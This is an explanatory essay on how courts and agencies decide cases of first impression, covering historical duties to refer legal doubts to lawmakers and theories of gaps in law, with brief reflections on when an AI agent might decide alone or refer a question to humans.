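# How courts and agencies decide unprecedented cases, and what an AI system could take from them about when to decide and when to refer

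## What is an unprecedented case, and why not refer every one?

A case of first impression raises a legal question that no binding rule or earlier decision in its legal system answers. According to Nolo's *Case of First Impression*, an entry in a legal dictionary for laypeople, the question may come from a recent or rarely used statute, and it need only be new within one court's jurisdiction. A question that Texas judges answered years ago may therefore still be new in Ohio. An Ohio judge may read the Texas decisions and scholarship about them but does not have to follow either.

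All American courts regularly decide unprecedented cases, according to *The Law of First Impression* (Griffin, 2025), but academics and the public focus almost entirely on whether judges respect precedent, meaning an earlier decision that a later decision-maker must follow or may draw on. *Universal De Novo Review* (Oldfather, 2009) describes the working understanding that courts must decide the disputes that come before them, so a court cannot decline a case because it lacks a precedent. The judge who first meets a new question must still choose whether to answer it or send it to a higher body, as must an official in a tax office or a licensing authority.

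### Four kinds of new case

Lawyers call a case new for at least four reasons, and they usually illustrate the differences with a one-line park regulation. In 1958 the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly drew the puzzle from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a case about whether an airplane was a vehicle under a federal statute against moving stolen vehicles across state lines.

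The bicycle is a case of doubtful meaning, in which a rule exists but it is unclear whether it covers the facts. Hart described a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertain ones. Later, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), he used "open texture" to mean that any general rule, however well it works in ordinary cases, will be indeterminate in some others. The phrase comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who wrote in German of the *Porosität der Begriffe* (porosity of concepts). *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) credits William Kneale with the English version. Waismann thought that no definition is exhaustive, partly because unforeseen conditions can always arise.

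Doubt about meaning is different from doubt about fact. If the park keeper cannot see whether the thing behind the hedge has an engine, a clearer regulation will not help. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, whose *Normative Systems* (1971) treats gaps in law formally, call doubt about fact a gap of knowledge and doubt that comes from a vague concept a gap of recognition. *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) examines this distinction. Most court cases involve doubt about fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that the parties usually agree about the law and disagree about who did what to whom, and that such cases create no precedent.

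A gap in the strict sense is a situation that no rule covers. Suppose a brass band starts playing in the park, the regulations contain nothing about music, and a neighbour wants the band to stop. Rodríguez, condensing Alchourrón and Bulygin, defines a normative gap as a case that the system of rules links to none of the available solutions (here, "must stop" and "may play on").

Whether gaps of this sort exist is disputed. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz denied it, and *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure* (Navarro 2024) reconstructs his argument in symbols. Let *p* be the act of stopping the music, and let L*Rp* mean that the law gives the band a conclusive reason to do *p*. In a gap, the law would neither give such a reason nor settle that there is none: ¬(L*Rp* ∨ L¬*Rp*). But Raz held that if the law gives no conclusive reason for an act, it thereby settles that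 there is none: ¬L*Rp* ↔ L¬*Rp*. Replacing L¬*Rp* with ¬L*Rp* turns the supposed gap into ¬(L*Rp* ∨ ¬L*Rp*), which is a contradiction. In everyday terms, the law permits whatever it does not prohibit, so the neighbour loses.

Navarro replies that the argument succeeds only by definition. If "permitted" just means "not prohibited", the closure rule is a tautology, and a judge cannot decide a lawsuit with a tautology. If judges have a duty to side with the band, that duty must come from a legal source. This seems right, and it matters for referral. On Raz's view, an official who finds no rule already knows that the claim fails and has nothing to refer. But if Navarro is right, "no rule, no claim" is itself a default rule, one that fixes the outcome when nothing else does, and someone must have adopted it.

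Rules may also conflict. A second regulation might require the gardeners to cart fallen trees out of the park by truck. Both rules would be clear, but the gardeners could not obey both. According to *Raz on Gaps*, inconsistent rules leave a gap only when the law has no way to decide which one is effective. Many legal systems have ways to decide, such as preferring the later rule to the earlier or the specific to the general, and these resolve many conflicts before anyone thinks of them as new.

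The most troublesome cases are those in which a rule clearly covers the facts but produces a result its makers did not foresee. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, answering Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), asked about patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Schauer finds this example slightly off because one might question whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle. He prefers another of Fuller's, in which a station forbids sleeping to keep homeless people from moving in, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. That rule clearly applies, because the passenger is asleep.

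*Riggs v. Palmer*, decided in New York in 1889, is a real example. Elmer Palmer killed his grandfather, whose will named him as an heir. The statute on wills made exceptions for fraud, duress and incapacity, but not for murder. The majority and the dissent agreed that the statute, read literally, gave Palmer the property, but the majority still refused to let him have it.

The boundaries between these kinds are not firm. Poggi (2022), in *Lacune e interpretazione giuridica in Normative systems*, argues against Alchourrón and Bulygin that interpretation constantly connects them. For example, a narrow reading of "vehicle" that excludes toy cars turns a doubt about meaning into a gap, and reading an unwritten exception for murderers into the wills statute removes the unforeseen result. The distinctions are still useful because some kinds are easier to notice than others. An official who looks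 for a rule on brass bands and finds none knows at once that a rule is missing, but a clerk who applies the wills statute to Elmer Palmer may notice nothing because the case looks routine.

### Why rules run out

Better drafting would not fix this. Hart gives two reasons, which he calls handicaps of any human lawmaker. The first is ignorance of fact. Nobody can list in advance all the combinations of circumstances that may arise. If the world had a finite number of features and we knew every way they could combine, a legislature could provide for each combination, and judges could apply the rules mechanically.

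The second is what Hart calls indeterminacy of aim, and it follows from the first. The makers of the park rule thought of cars, buses and motorcycles, and decided that quiet was worth excluding them. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The makers never considered whether some quiet should give way to the child's pleasure, so the problem is not that they worded their decision badly. Somebody now has to choose between the two interests, and the choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

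A legal system can avoid this choice by freezing the meaning of "vehicle" (anything with wheels and a motor, say) and applying that definition in every case. Hart objects that the lawmaker then settles future questions "in advance, but also in the dark", though people can at least predict what officials will do. *On the Open Texture of Law* (Schauer, 2011) disputes Hart's claim that law necessarily has an open texture beyond that of the language its rules are written in. If Schauer is right, reopening a clear rule when it gives a bad result is a policy that some legal systems adopt and others could refuse. All of them would still have to decide whether a bicycle is a vehicle, but the sleeping passenger would be a problem only where officials may look past the words of the rule.

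None of this makes law mostly uncertain. Hart insisted that people apply most rules to themselves every day without asking anyone. The disputes that reach appeal courts are a skewed sample. Schauer cites Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar of the 1930s, who thought litigated cases were about as unrepresentative of disputes in general as homicidal mania is of normal life.

### Who decides, and when

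Trial courts, at the bottom of a court system, hear witnesses, find the facts and apply the law. Courts of appeal review the result, and a supreme court usually sits at the top. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a lower court must follow the decisions of the courts above it and cannot overrule them. A US federal trial judge, for example, must follow the court of appeals for the region, or circuit, in which the judge sits. Higher courts need not follow lower ones. Most appeal courts also follow their own past decisions, with a limited power to overrule them. American appeal courts generally decide questions of law without deferring to the trial judge's view, which lawyers call de novo review. Oldfather concludes that de novo review and the duty to decide together require those courts to make law in every case with a contested legal issue.

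A legislature delegates rule-making to an agency when it sees that cases in some field will vary too much for one uniform rule. It sets a broad standard (Hart's examples are a "fair rate" and a "safe system" of work) and leaves the detailed rules to the agency, which knows the field. Within the agency, caseworkers typically apply those rules to individual files, supervisors check their work, and a head office writes the instructions that both follow. The head office can issue a general instruction about a problem before anyone has brought a claim, whereas a court has to wait for a dispute. It can also often correct a caseworker without an appeal. Courts are separate from the agency and may review its decisions.

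The child waiting at the park gate with a toy car can also illustrate precedent, discretion, referral and appeal, which can occur in either structure. If the head keeper turned away a motor scooter last year and the gatekeeper must treat that decision as a guide, it is a precedent. The gatekeeper must either follow it or distinguish it by pointing to a difference that matters, such as the scooter's noise. If the regulations leave small vehicles to the gatekeeper's judgment, the gatekeeper has discretion and may let the child in or keep the child out. In a referral, the gatekeeper telephones the parks department for a decision and acts on the reply; people who write about AI more often call this escalation. In an appeal, the gatekeeper decides first, the parent complains, and the department then upholds or reverses the decision. Referral delays every case in which it is used, whereas appeal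 takes no extra time unless somebody objects, though a reversal may then come after the child has gone home.

### The trouble with "refer whatever is new"

Suppose the department, worried about mistakes, orders the gatekeeper to refer anything new. The order has no definite content. No two cases are identical, since they differ at least in time or place, and Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, adds that any two things share some properties and not others, so anyone can call them alike or unlike. Two cases are similar only under some criterion, as Sinclair puts it, and everything about precedent depends on which criterion the judge uses. Schauer concludes that judges ascribe likeness to cases, by treating some differences as irrelevant, rather than discovering it.

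Griffin says that in American practice, whether an issue is one of first impression depends entirely on the level of abstraction at which someone describes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. A woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ginger beer could be described as a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, or an object that can injure people if its maker is careless. A later plaintiff who falls ill from a bad pie has a new case if the ginger beer is described as a beverage, but not if it is described as a consumable.

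A gatekeeper who describes cases in enough detail will find every one new and refer them all, while one who describes them coarsely enough will refer none. Before the gatekeeper can follow the order, somebody has to decide which differences matter, and that is the same sort of judgment the order was meant to take out of the gatekeeper's hands. Asking the department whether a case is new enough to refer doesn't help, because the gatekeeper would have to ask about every case.

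Even a department with unlimited time would have no precedent for the toy car. It could not look up what the makers of the rule wanted either, because on Hart's account they had formed no wish on the point. Referral changes who makes the choice, but someone still has to make it. Hart observes that a chain of appeals must end in a final judgment by people who can err like anyone else. He also says that there may be "no answer—only answers" to doubts about a constitution's most basic rule.

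Some questions should still be referred. A department can give one answer for all the gates in the city, it may have more time and expertise than the gatekeeper, and it may have a stronger claim to decide how much quiet the public should give up. These are good reasons to refer a question such as whether to admit electric scooters, but weak reasons to refer a question about one child on one afternoon. Lawmakers in Prussia and revolutionary France ordered judges to refer their doubts to a higher authority, and neither arrangement lasted.

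The same difficulty arises for an AI agent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, cites Hart's two handicaps, and asks whether anyone can specify in advance, in ordinary language, how a decision-maker should act in truly new situations. Telling an agent to defer to a human whenever a situation is unfamiliar may work well enough for a short deployment on a narrow task. Over years of service, however, prices, laws, software and the people it deals with all change, and every situation comes to differ in some respect from anything in its training or instructions. If the agent treats each difference as a reason to ask, it asks constantly, and the humans who answer have often never met the situation either. There are proofs that an agent can safely ask less and less often, but they rest on assumptions about the world it acts in. Without those assumptions, the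 agent, like the gatekeeper, needs a test beyond unfamiliarity to pick out the differences worth asking about.

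## What happened when judges had to refer every doubt to the lawmaker?

In the second half of the eighteenth century, Austrian judges had to refer their doubts about the law to the sovereign, Prussian judges to a royal commission and French judges to the national legislature. The Austrian duty in its strictest form lasted about four years, and the Prussian one about seventeen. French judges lost the option of asking the legislature around 1800, but a narrower procedure for deadlocks between courts lasted, in changing forms, until 1837.

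All three schemes came out of codification, the effort to replace a mass of Roman law, local custom and court practice with one written book of laws. *The European Natural Law Codes* (Lücke, 2012) describes the disorder the codifiers wanted to end. Most of the Roman sources were in Latin, the commentators contradicted each other, and lawsuits were slow, costly and hard to predict. If a clear code could answer every question, a judge who interpreted it could only make it less clear.

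### Austria

The first of these rules appears in the Codex Theresianus, a draft civil code that Maria Theresa's jurists prepared for her Austrian and Bohemian lands. The part they drafted in 1758 allowed a judge to decide a case that fully matched one the law had already settled, on the ground that the ruler should not be troubled needlessly. Before anyone had tried the scheme, the drafters evidently expected judges to refer too many questions. But a nervous judge could always find some difference that kept a case from matching fully.

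In 1772 a critic named Goldegg warned that references would be expensive and that a flood of queries would follow. Maria Theresa never brought the draft into force, but her son Joseph II went further, narrowing judges' freedom in his procedure code of 1781 and again in his civil code of 1786. Under section 26 of the civil code, a judge had to ask the sovereign for instruction when it was doubtful whether the law covered the case, when the law seemed obscure, or when there were very weighty objections to following it. The last ground covered clear rules with bad results, so the New York judges who disinherited Elmer Palmer would have had to ask the sovereign before deciding.

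Within months the government could see that judges had become timid about deciding anything alone, as a court decree of 7 March 1787 (an order from the ruler's court, not from a court of law) shows. On 22 February 1791, under Joseph's brother Leopold II, the government backed away from requiring judges to refer every doubt.

The 1797 code for West Galicia, a newly acquired Polish territory, instead required a judge who found no answer in the wording or in similar cases to turn to natural principles of law, meaning principles that reason can find without a statute. Kepplinger, a scholar of Roman law at Linz, says this code came directly before the final drafting of the general Austrian civil code, which kept the same solution and came into force on 1 January 1812.

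### Prussia

Frederick the Great thought badly of judges. In 1779 his courts ruled against a miller named Arnold, who had stopped paying rent and complained that a landowner upstream had taken his water. Frederick sided with the miller, overturned the judgment, dismissed his chancellor and jailed several of the judges. Lücke quotes him as saying that year that unjust judges were more dangerous than a pack of thieves and deserved double penalties. In April 1780 Frederick ordered the new chancellor, Johann Heinrich Casimir von Carmer, to reform the justice system and the laws together. The law commission that was to answer judges' questions began work the following year.

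The code itself came into force in 1794, eight years after Frederick's death. It had some 19,000 paragraphs, one of which forbade cooking in copper pots without a tin coating. Its rules for doubtful cases, as Ben Marschke translates them in *The General Law Code for the Prussian States*, work as follows:

- Section 46: the judge may give a law no meaning except the one that follows from its words, their context, or its immediate and unquestionable reason.
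- Section 47: a judge who finds the meaning doubtful must put the doubt to the law commission, without naming the parties, and ask for a ruling.
- Section 48: the judge must base the decision on that ruling, but the parties keep their usual rights of appeal.
- Section 49: a judge who finds no law for the case must look for accepted general principles and for provisions on similar cases, "as best he can".
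- Section 50: the judge must at the same time notify the chief of justice of the supposed gap.

So a Prussian judge had more freedom when the law was silent than when it was unclear. The reason lay in other provisions of the code, reproduced by Lücke, which reserved to the king both the right to make laws and the right to issue binding declarations about them. A judge who chose between two readings of a royal law was competing with the king over what the king had meant, whereas a judge who found no law at all contradicted nobody. But the boundary between unclear and silent law was blurred, as Poggi pointed out. A judge who did not want to wait for Berlin could, at least in principle, read the unclear law narrowly, announce that no law applied, and decide the case that day.

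Leaving out the parties' names made it harder for the commission to favour a litigant and gave its ruling the form of a general rule. It also made the commissioners depend on the judge's description of the problem, so if the judge framed the question badly, they would answer the wrong one. They could not resolve doubts about the facts.

Sections 49 and 50 required judges to decide first and report afterwards, and this idea lasted longest. Litigants got a judgment without waiting for an answer from the capital. The report went to the chief of justice, who could start work on a new law. Section 14 barred retroactive laws, so any resulting rule would govern only later disputes. If the judge guessed badly, the damage was limited to one case and the loser could appeal, but the first litigants still bore that risk. The sections also did not require the chief of justice to act on a report, and a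 judge who failed to notice a gap in the law would not report it.

The commission's rulings affected cases well beyond those that prompted them. On 14 August 1794, a Prussian court deciding a lawsuit between Dorothea Barthel and a journeyman relied on a commission ruling from September 1783, by then published in a printed collection. The court also considered the new code but declined to apply it to earlier events. Although the code told judges to disregard older judgments, the court used the commission's ruling much as an English judge would use a precedent.

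In March 1798, a cabinet order released judges from the duty to refer doubts about unclear laws, and an appendix to the code made the change permanent in 1803. The judge was to resolve the doubt by the ordinary rules of interpretation, then report the unclear law to the chief of justice so that future legislation could address it. Prussia had already been using this procedure for cases that no law covered.

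The usual explanation is that the plan defeated itself. Frederick wanted a code so detailed that no doubt could arise, but the commission ended up issuing many volumes of supplementary rules, and the courts could not help being influenced by earlier decisions. After the reform, judges were slow to interpret the law more freely. Studies of Prussian judgments suggest that the ban on interpretation continued to affect them in the early years, and that the supreme court in Berlin began to draw more freely on legal scholarship and drafting records only from about 1837. In divorce cases it went on following the wording closely.

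### France

The French revolutionaries had their own reasons to distrust judges. Before 1789 the high courts, called *parlements*, had issued general rules as well as judgments, and Lücke records that they blocked attempts to codify private law because they feared for their privileges. The Revolution put an elected legislature in charge of the law and tried to confine judges to applying it. In *Juge et partie*, Desrayaud (2019) describes the judge's remaining role as that of a faithful servant who carries out the law mechanically.

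A statute of 16–24 August 1790 forbade courts to make general rules and required them to turn to the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a law or make a new one. This procedure is called the optional *référé législatif*, or reference to the legislature, because judges decided when to refer a question.

Compulsory referral came three months later. The National Assembly's decree of 27 November 1790, printed in the *Archives parlementaires*, set up a Tribunal de cassation "beside the legislature". The tribunal could annul a judgment for breach of procedure or for an express violation of the text of a law, but it did not decide who should win. It sent the case to another court, which could rule the same way as the first. If the tribunal annulled that judgment too, and a third court then agreed with the first two, the question had to go to the legislature, which passed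 a decree declaring what the law meant. The tribunal had to follow that decree.

The inheritance law of 17 nivôse year II (6 January 1794) shows how much work these referrals could create. It required equal shares among heirs and applied retroactively to deaths since July 1789, which reopened family settlements all over the country. Within months the legislature had to answer dozens of questions about it. Even the Tribunal de cassation, the country's highest court, sent a reference on the meaning and effects of several articles. The deputy Jacqueminot reported on that reference for a special commission, and his *Rapport fait par Jacqueminot* fills nearly forty printed pages. The heirs had to wait for the result of this parliamentary inquiry.

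Ten years of referring every doubt to the lawmaker left French judges reluctant to decide. Belleau's *Pouvoir judiciaire et codification* (1997) describes a climate of surveillance in which judges became dependent or extremely cautious and handed their responsibilities to bodies of a legislative kind. The judges had lived through the Terror and still feared the guillotine.

Their caution is on record because in 1801 the government sent the draft Civil Code to 27 courts of appeal and to the Tribunal de cassation for comment. Eight of the appeal courts offered nothing on the preliminary book, which dealt with laws and judges in general. Many of the others asked for tighter limits on themselves, although the drafters wanted to leave them room. The court at Lyon wrote that a judge must be a slave of the law. The court at Rennes wanted complete lists, because nobody could extend the law from one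 case to another where it was silent. The draft exempted people in their seventies, married women and unmarried women from imprisonment for debt, and the court at Amiens concluded that widows were not exempt unless the text was changed. The drafters had clearly forgotten widows, and the court could have settled the matter quickly by comparing them with the other two groups of women.

The judges' reluctance to interpret came partly from fear, but Desrayaud also connects it with an Enlightenment belief, which Montesquieu had made common, that a judgment should never be one judge's private opinion. Some courts also wanted definitions partly because the government had appointed many lower judges in a hurry, and the appeal courts may have doubted their ability. But the comments still show how a decade without responsibility for hard questions had affected the profession, since most of these judges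 did not ask for the power to interpret even when the drafters were offering it.

### Article 4 and Portalis's argument

Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, reproduced from the official 1804 edition in Criminocorpus' *Code civil* (2024), a judge who refuses to decide "under pretext of the silence, obscurity or insufficiency of the law" can be prosecuted for denial of justice. The Penal Code of 1810 added a fine and a ban from public office of five to twenty years. Many other legal systems now require judges to decide, often without threatening punishment.

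Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of the four drafters, had set out the reasons in January 1801 in the Preliminary Address that accompanied the draft. He argued that a legislature cannot foresee everything and should not try, but should lay down general maxims. He thought that clear statutory text decides few lawsuits, and that courts have always settled most of them by general principles, custom and legal learning.

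He then argued that disputes cannot wait, because the sovereign's first duty is to provide justice, and because people whose quarrel the courts leave open may settle it themselves, perhaps by force. He also denied that the legislature would do better, since it can be misled as easily as a court when it rules on a live dispute between two people. France would also be reviving the rescripts of the Roman emperors, which were rulings on individual petitions that then passed for law.

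Portalis's last reason was accountability. He conceded that a judge without a clear text has arbitrary power, but he called it "regulated, timid and circumspect", because a higher court can reverse the judge and the state can prosecute a corrupt one. A legislature deciding the same case would have absolute power and answer to nobody. He limited these arguments to civil disputes. In criminal cases he wanted precise laws and no additions by judges, since only an existing text can justify a punishment.

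In December 1801, Mailla-Garat attacked the draft in the Tribunate, the chamber that debated bills, as an assault on citizens' rights. He argued that citizens are bound by a law because they consented to it through their representatives, and that no one has consented to a judge's reading of it. Portalis's points about delay and foresight do not answer this objection, since it may still be better to wait for an answer from the right body than to get a quick one from the wrong body. His point about accountability comes closer, but it holds only for the single case, where a litigant can appeal a court's decision but not parliament's. Voters can remove legislators, but they could no longer remove French judges, whom the government now appointed.

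The final code kept the drafters' rule that a judge may not refuse a case because the law is silent, but dropped their guidance on what the judge should use instead. Their preliminary book had 39 articles, and by Belleau's account the courts' criticism helped cut it to six. One of the articles removed made the judge a "minister of equity" where no precise law existed, with natural law and accepted custom as guides. The court of appeal in Paris had been willing to accept something similar and had even proposed wording close to Article 4.

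### How much of this was overload?

There is some evidence, though limited, that the three schemes failed because judges referred too many questions. There seems to be no agreed count, for any of the three countries, of how many questions judges referred or how long they waited for answers. Goldegg only predicted a flood of questions. The Prussian volumes and the decrees on the inheritance law are evidence of a heavy load, but they can't be used to calculate a rate per judge or per year.

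The dates suggest another cause, because in each country the duty to refer gave way soon after the government changed hands. Joseph II died in February 1790, and the Austrian retreat came a year later, while Leopold was withdrawing many of his brother's reforms. Frederick William III inherited the Prussian throne in November 1797, and the order releasing the judges followed within four months. Napoleon Bonaparte took power in France in November 1799, and the law that reorganised the courts in March 1800 did not mention the référé. This does not rule out overload, since a new ruler may have been acting on old complaints about delay. But rulers had created these duties largely because they distrusted their judges and wanted one source of law for the whole country, and those motives could fade even if judges referred as many questions as before. The French government, for instance, had less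 reason to fear judges once it was choosing them.

Distrust also increased the number of questions. Judges in Frederick's Prussia had reason to fear the fate of the judges in the miller's case if they decided wrongly. They risked nothing by referring a question, and the litigants suffered from the delay. Judges with those incentives will refer questions they could easily have answered, so the number of references reflects their fear as well as the novelty of their cases. Article 4 changed the incentives by penalizing judges who refused to decide.

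The bans on judge-made law probably led to more referrals, because the same doubt can come up again in every town if one court's answer does not count in the next. Prussia reduced this repetition by printing the commission's rulings. The French legislature could settle a doubt for the whole country by decree, but each decree took time from an assembly that was also dealing with a revolution and a war.

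The later history of the compulsory référé is the best test of the overload theory, because the procedure could never have overwhelmed the legislature with questions. A case reached it only after several courts had defied the Tribunal de cassation on the same point. France still spent three decades looking for someone other than the legislature to answer. A law of 1807 gave the task to the government, acting through its Council of State, so the executive now interpreted the law in the middle of a lawsuit. A law of 1828 let the third court make the final decision in the case and sent the question to the king afterwards, so that the government could propose a clarifying law in the next session of parliament. This was the Prussian method of deciding first and reporting later. Litigants no longer had to wait for an answer, but a regional court could now prevail over the highest court in the country,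 and until a new law passed, the next court to face the question could disagree again.

The law of 1 April 1837, the *Loi relative à l'autorité des arrêts rendus par la Cour de cassation*, finally required the third court to follow the Cour de cassation (the renamed tribunal) on the point of law after a second annulment on the same grounds. Lawsuits needed a final decision, and a political body was poorly suited to give one. The volume of referrals cannot have been the main reason for the change, because French courts still sent their most persistent disagreements upward after 1837. Other judges now resolved them, as in most modern referral procedures.

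## How does a court decide when no rule or precedent covers the case?

Most modern legal systems share the French rule that a judge must decide. *Non Liquet* (1974) explains that a judge cannot refuse because the facts are unclear, or because the law is unclear or missing. The Latin title means "it is not clear". A Roman judge could plead *non liquet* to postpone a decision or to withdraw personally from making it, but international lawyers now use the phrase for a whole court's refusal to decide because the law does not settle the case.

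In 1921 the Italian legal philosopher Giorgio Del Vecchio supported Portalis's case against delay by comparing judges with scholars. He reasoned that a historian or a biologist can admit ignorance because people can carry on with their lives while scholars argue, but a judge has to decide the lawsuit.

Many legal codes, unlike the French one, list the sources a judge may use. An Italian judge who finds no precise provision looks to provisions on similar cases, and then to the general principles of the state's legal order. Under Catholic canon law, a judge who cannot reach moral certainty must declare the claim unproved and release the defendant.

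### The Swiss judge as legislator

Article 1 of the *Swiss Civil Code* (1907) expressly requires courts to make a rule when neither the code nor customary law supplies one. Suppose a court has to decide whether a brass band may play in a park next to somebody's house. It first applies any provision of the code that covers the question by its wording or interpretation. If there is none, it looks for customary law, such as an old and accepted practice that bands stop at dusk. If there is no custom either, it must decide "in accordance with the rule that it would make as legislator".

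In this last step, the judge has to frame a rule as well as reach a verdict. The rule must suit every band and every neighbour, including people who are not in court, so the judge cannot simply favour the more sympathetic neighbour. The result still settles only the one lawsuit, and parliament can replace the rule. A judge also lacks some of a legislator's tools. Parliament can set up a licensing office or pick ten o'clock as a closing time, whereas a judge would struggle to justify ten o'clock over half past nine.

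The article also limits the judge's freedom by requiring the judge to consider legal scholarship and earlier decisions. The French text uses *s'inspire* (draws inspiration from them), which leaves more room to depart from a poor precedent than "shall follow" in the English translation. The website droit-bilingue.ch prints the two versions side by side, but the English one has no legal force.

Mailla-Garat complained in 1801 that no citizen had consented to a judge's reading of the law. A Swiss judge can at least answer that the legislature delegated the choice to judges.

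### Pierson v. Post

Judges in common-law countries, where much of the law comes from past decisions, usually have no such article. In the early 1800s, Lodowick Post was hunting a fox with hounds on a Long Island beach when a man named Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued before a local justice and won. Pierson took the case to New York's highest common-law court, the Supreme Court of Judicature, which decided *Pierson v Post* in 1805.

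Both sides agreed that a fox is a wild animal and that a person can acquire a wild animal only by "occupancy", meaning taking possession of it. The remaining question was which acts count as occupancy. Judge Daniel Tompkins called this "a novel and nice question", using "nice" in the old sense of "subtle".

Tompkins found little help in English cases, since most were decided under statutes or involved disputes between a hunter and a landowner. He distinguished one about ducks because the plaintiff had owned the pond they were on. He then consulted the Roman emperor Justinian's *Institutes*, two thirteenth-century English treatises, and European writers on natural law, none of which bound American courts. Under several of these, a hunter possessed a wild animal only by actually taking it. Tompkins accepted a correction by one of the European writers, Jean Barbeyrac, that a hunter also possesses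 an animal he has trapped, or has mortally wounded and is still chasing. Post had done neither, so the court ruled against him.

The books Tompkins cited did not really settle the matter. He wrote that Barbeyrac was far from treating pursuit alone as enough for ownership, but in a note that the Ames Foundation reproduces, Barbeyrac says that until the hunter gives up the chase, the animal belongs to the hunter "as much as can be". Hugo Grotius, another of Tompkins's authorities, wrote just after the passage Tompkins quoted that a country's own law could provide otherwise. The decision therefore depends more on Tompkins's own reason. He wanted certainty and public peace, and feared endless quarrels if merely seeing or chasing an animal gave someone a right to sue.

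Judge Brockholst Livingston dissented. He joked that the parties should have taken the dispute to a panel of sportsmen. But since they had come to court, the judges had to decide "from the partial lights we possess" and leave a higher tribunal to correct any mistake. He argued that foxes raid farmyards, and that nobody would keep hounds to hunt them if a "saucy intruder" could take the fox after a day's chase. He would have given the fox to a pursuer who had a reasonable prospect of catching it.

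Both judges were predicting how hunters would behave, and neither had any evidence. But Tompkins's rule seems easier to apply, because a court can more easily tell who took the fox than whether the hounds would have caught it.

Later courts could read the case narrowly, to mean that chasing a fox across unowned land gives no right against a person who kills it, or broadly, to mean that any unowned thing, perhaps a whale or a pocket of natural gas, belongs to whoever first brings it under control. The remarks about traps and mortal wounds are less likely to bind later courts because the outcome did not depend on them. According to *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (Tyler, 2020), most courts treat a statement as binding only if the outcome required it. Several state courts and one federal court of appeals also treat as binding any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case.

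### Do judges make the law or find it?

On Hart's view, Tompkins made new law. *Second-Order Decisions in Rights Conflicts* (Nelson and Schwartzman, 2023) quotes Hart's claim that every legal system has some "legally unregulated cases", in which the law dictates no decision either way. In such cases the judge has discretion and should choose as a conscientious legislator would, though within tighter limits. Judges can fill only the gap raised by the lawsuit before them, must give general reasons, and cannot use the case to reform a whole field of law.

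The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued from 1967 onwards that law contains principles as well as rules, so judges can still decide a case by law when no rule covers it. A rule either applies or does not, while a principle has weight, and a weightier principle can override it. When the New York court refused to let the murderer Elmer Palmer inherit, it relied on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin took this as evidence that judges who rely on principles are still applying law.

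In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin described the method through an imaginary judge called Hercules, who has unlimited time and skill. Hercules looks for interpretations that fit the past decisions well enough, then picks the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo gives the example of an English mother who suffered severe shock when she reached a hospital and saw what a road accident had done to her family. Earlier courts had compensated people who were at the scene of an accident or arrived soon afterwards. Those decisions fit both a rule limited to such people and a rule that covers anyone whose shock was foreseeable. Hercules must ask which rule better justifies the law as a whole, and Dworkin held that this question nearly always has a right answer.

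Dworkin's main objection to Hart was that if a judge creates a duty at the trial, the loser is held liable for breaking a rule that did not exist when they acted. Hart replied that in a truly open case neither side had settled law to rely on, so the judge disappoints no justified expectation. His reply is persuasive for Pierson and Post, since no lawyer could have told them who owned the fox. Dworkin also objected that judges have no democratic authority to make law. Hart answered that legislatures already delegate limited rule-making to officials.

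Dworkin's account is weak because real judges lack the abilities of Hercules, his imagined ideal judge. Two careful judges can follow his method and disagree, and no test will show which is right. Dworkin answered that disagreement does not prove there is no right answer. That is true, but it gives the judge little help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes cases in which the opposing arguments are equally strong or cannot be ranked, so more than one outcome would be free of error. A judge may also not know which theory of law is correct. Cox (2023) argues that such a judge should sometimes decide against the theory she prefers. That could happen when her own theory slightly favours one side and a rival theory she takes seriously strongly favours the other.

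The two views imply different duties for a decision-maker with no personal mandate, such as a clerk, a private arbitrator or an AI system. If Hart is right, filling a gap is a small act of legislation, so someone with authority must have delegated that power. A clerk without it should refer the question or apply a default rule, and a clerk who has it should say openly that the decision was a choice. If Dworkin is right, the clerk needs no power to make law but must reason from principles that the community's past decisions support and explain the reasoning so that others can check it. The danger is that clerks will treat their own values as the community's principles. This danger is greatest in new cases because, as Caputo notes, values play a larger role the further a case lies from precedent.

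Hart's view is the safer working assumption. If it is wrong, the clerk will sometimes refer a question that already had an answer, but relying on Dworkin's view when it is wrong will lead the clerk to make law without permission while believing that this is only applying the law.

### Default rules

A court can often end a case without settling the hard question in it. One way is to use a tiebreaker, which *On Law's Tiebreakers* (Samaha, 2010) defines as a "lexically inferior" decision rule, meaning one that matters only if the considerations ranked above it leave a tie. A penalty shootout, for example, matters only if a soccer match ends level.

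The burden of proof deals with doubt about facts. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not, so the claimant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Federal Tax Procedure (2026), a blog on tax litigation, compares this to the baseball saying that a tie goes to the runner, and draws a parallel with disputes over what a statute means.

Under the rule of lenity, judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. English judges developed the rule in the seventeenth century as Parliament extended the death penalty to more crimes. One justification is that people deserve fair warning of what is criminal. Johnson (2025), in *Major-Questions Lenity*, stresses another, that important policy questions belong to the legislature. A reading that is too lenient is also easier to correct than one that is too harsh, because the legislature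 can rewrite the statute but nobody can give a prisoner back the lost years. Where no statute covers the conduct at all, the principle of no punishment without law requires an acquittal. This principle is a closure rule of the kind Navarro described, which somebody had to adopt.

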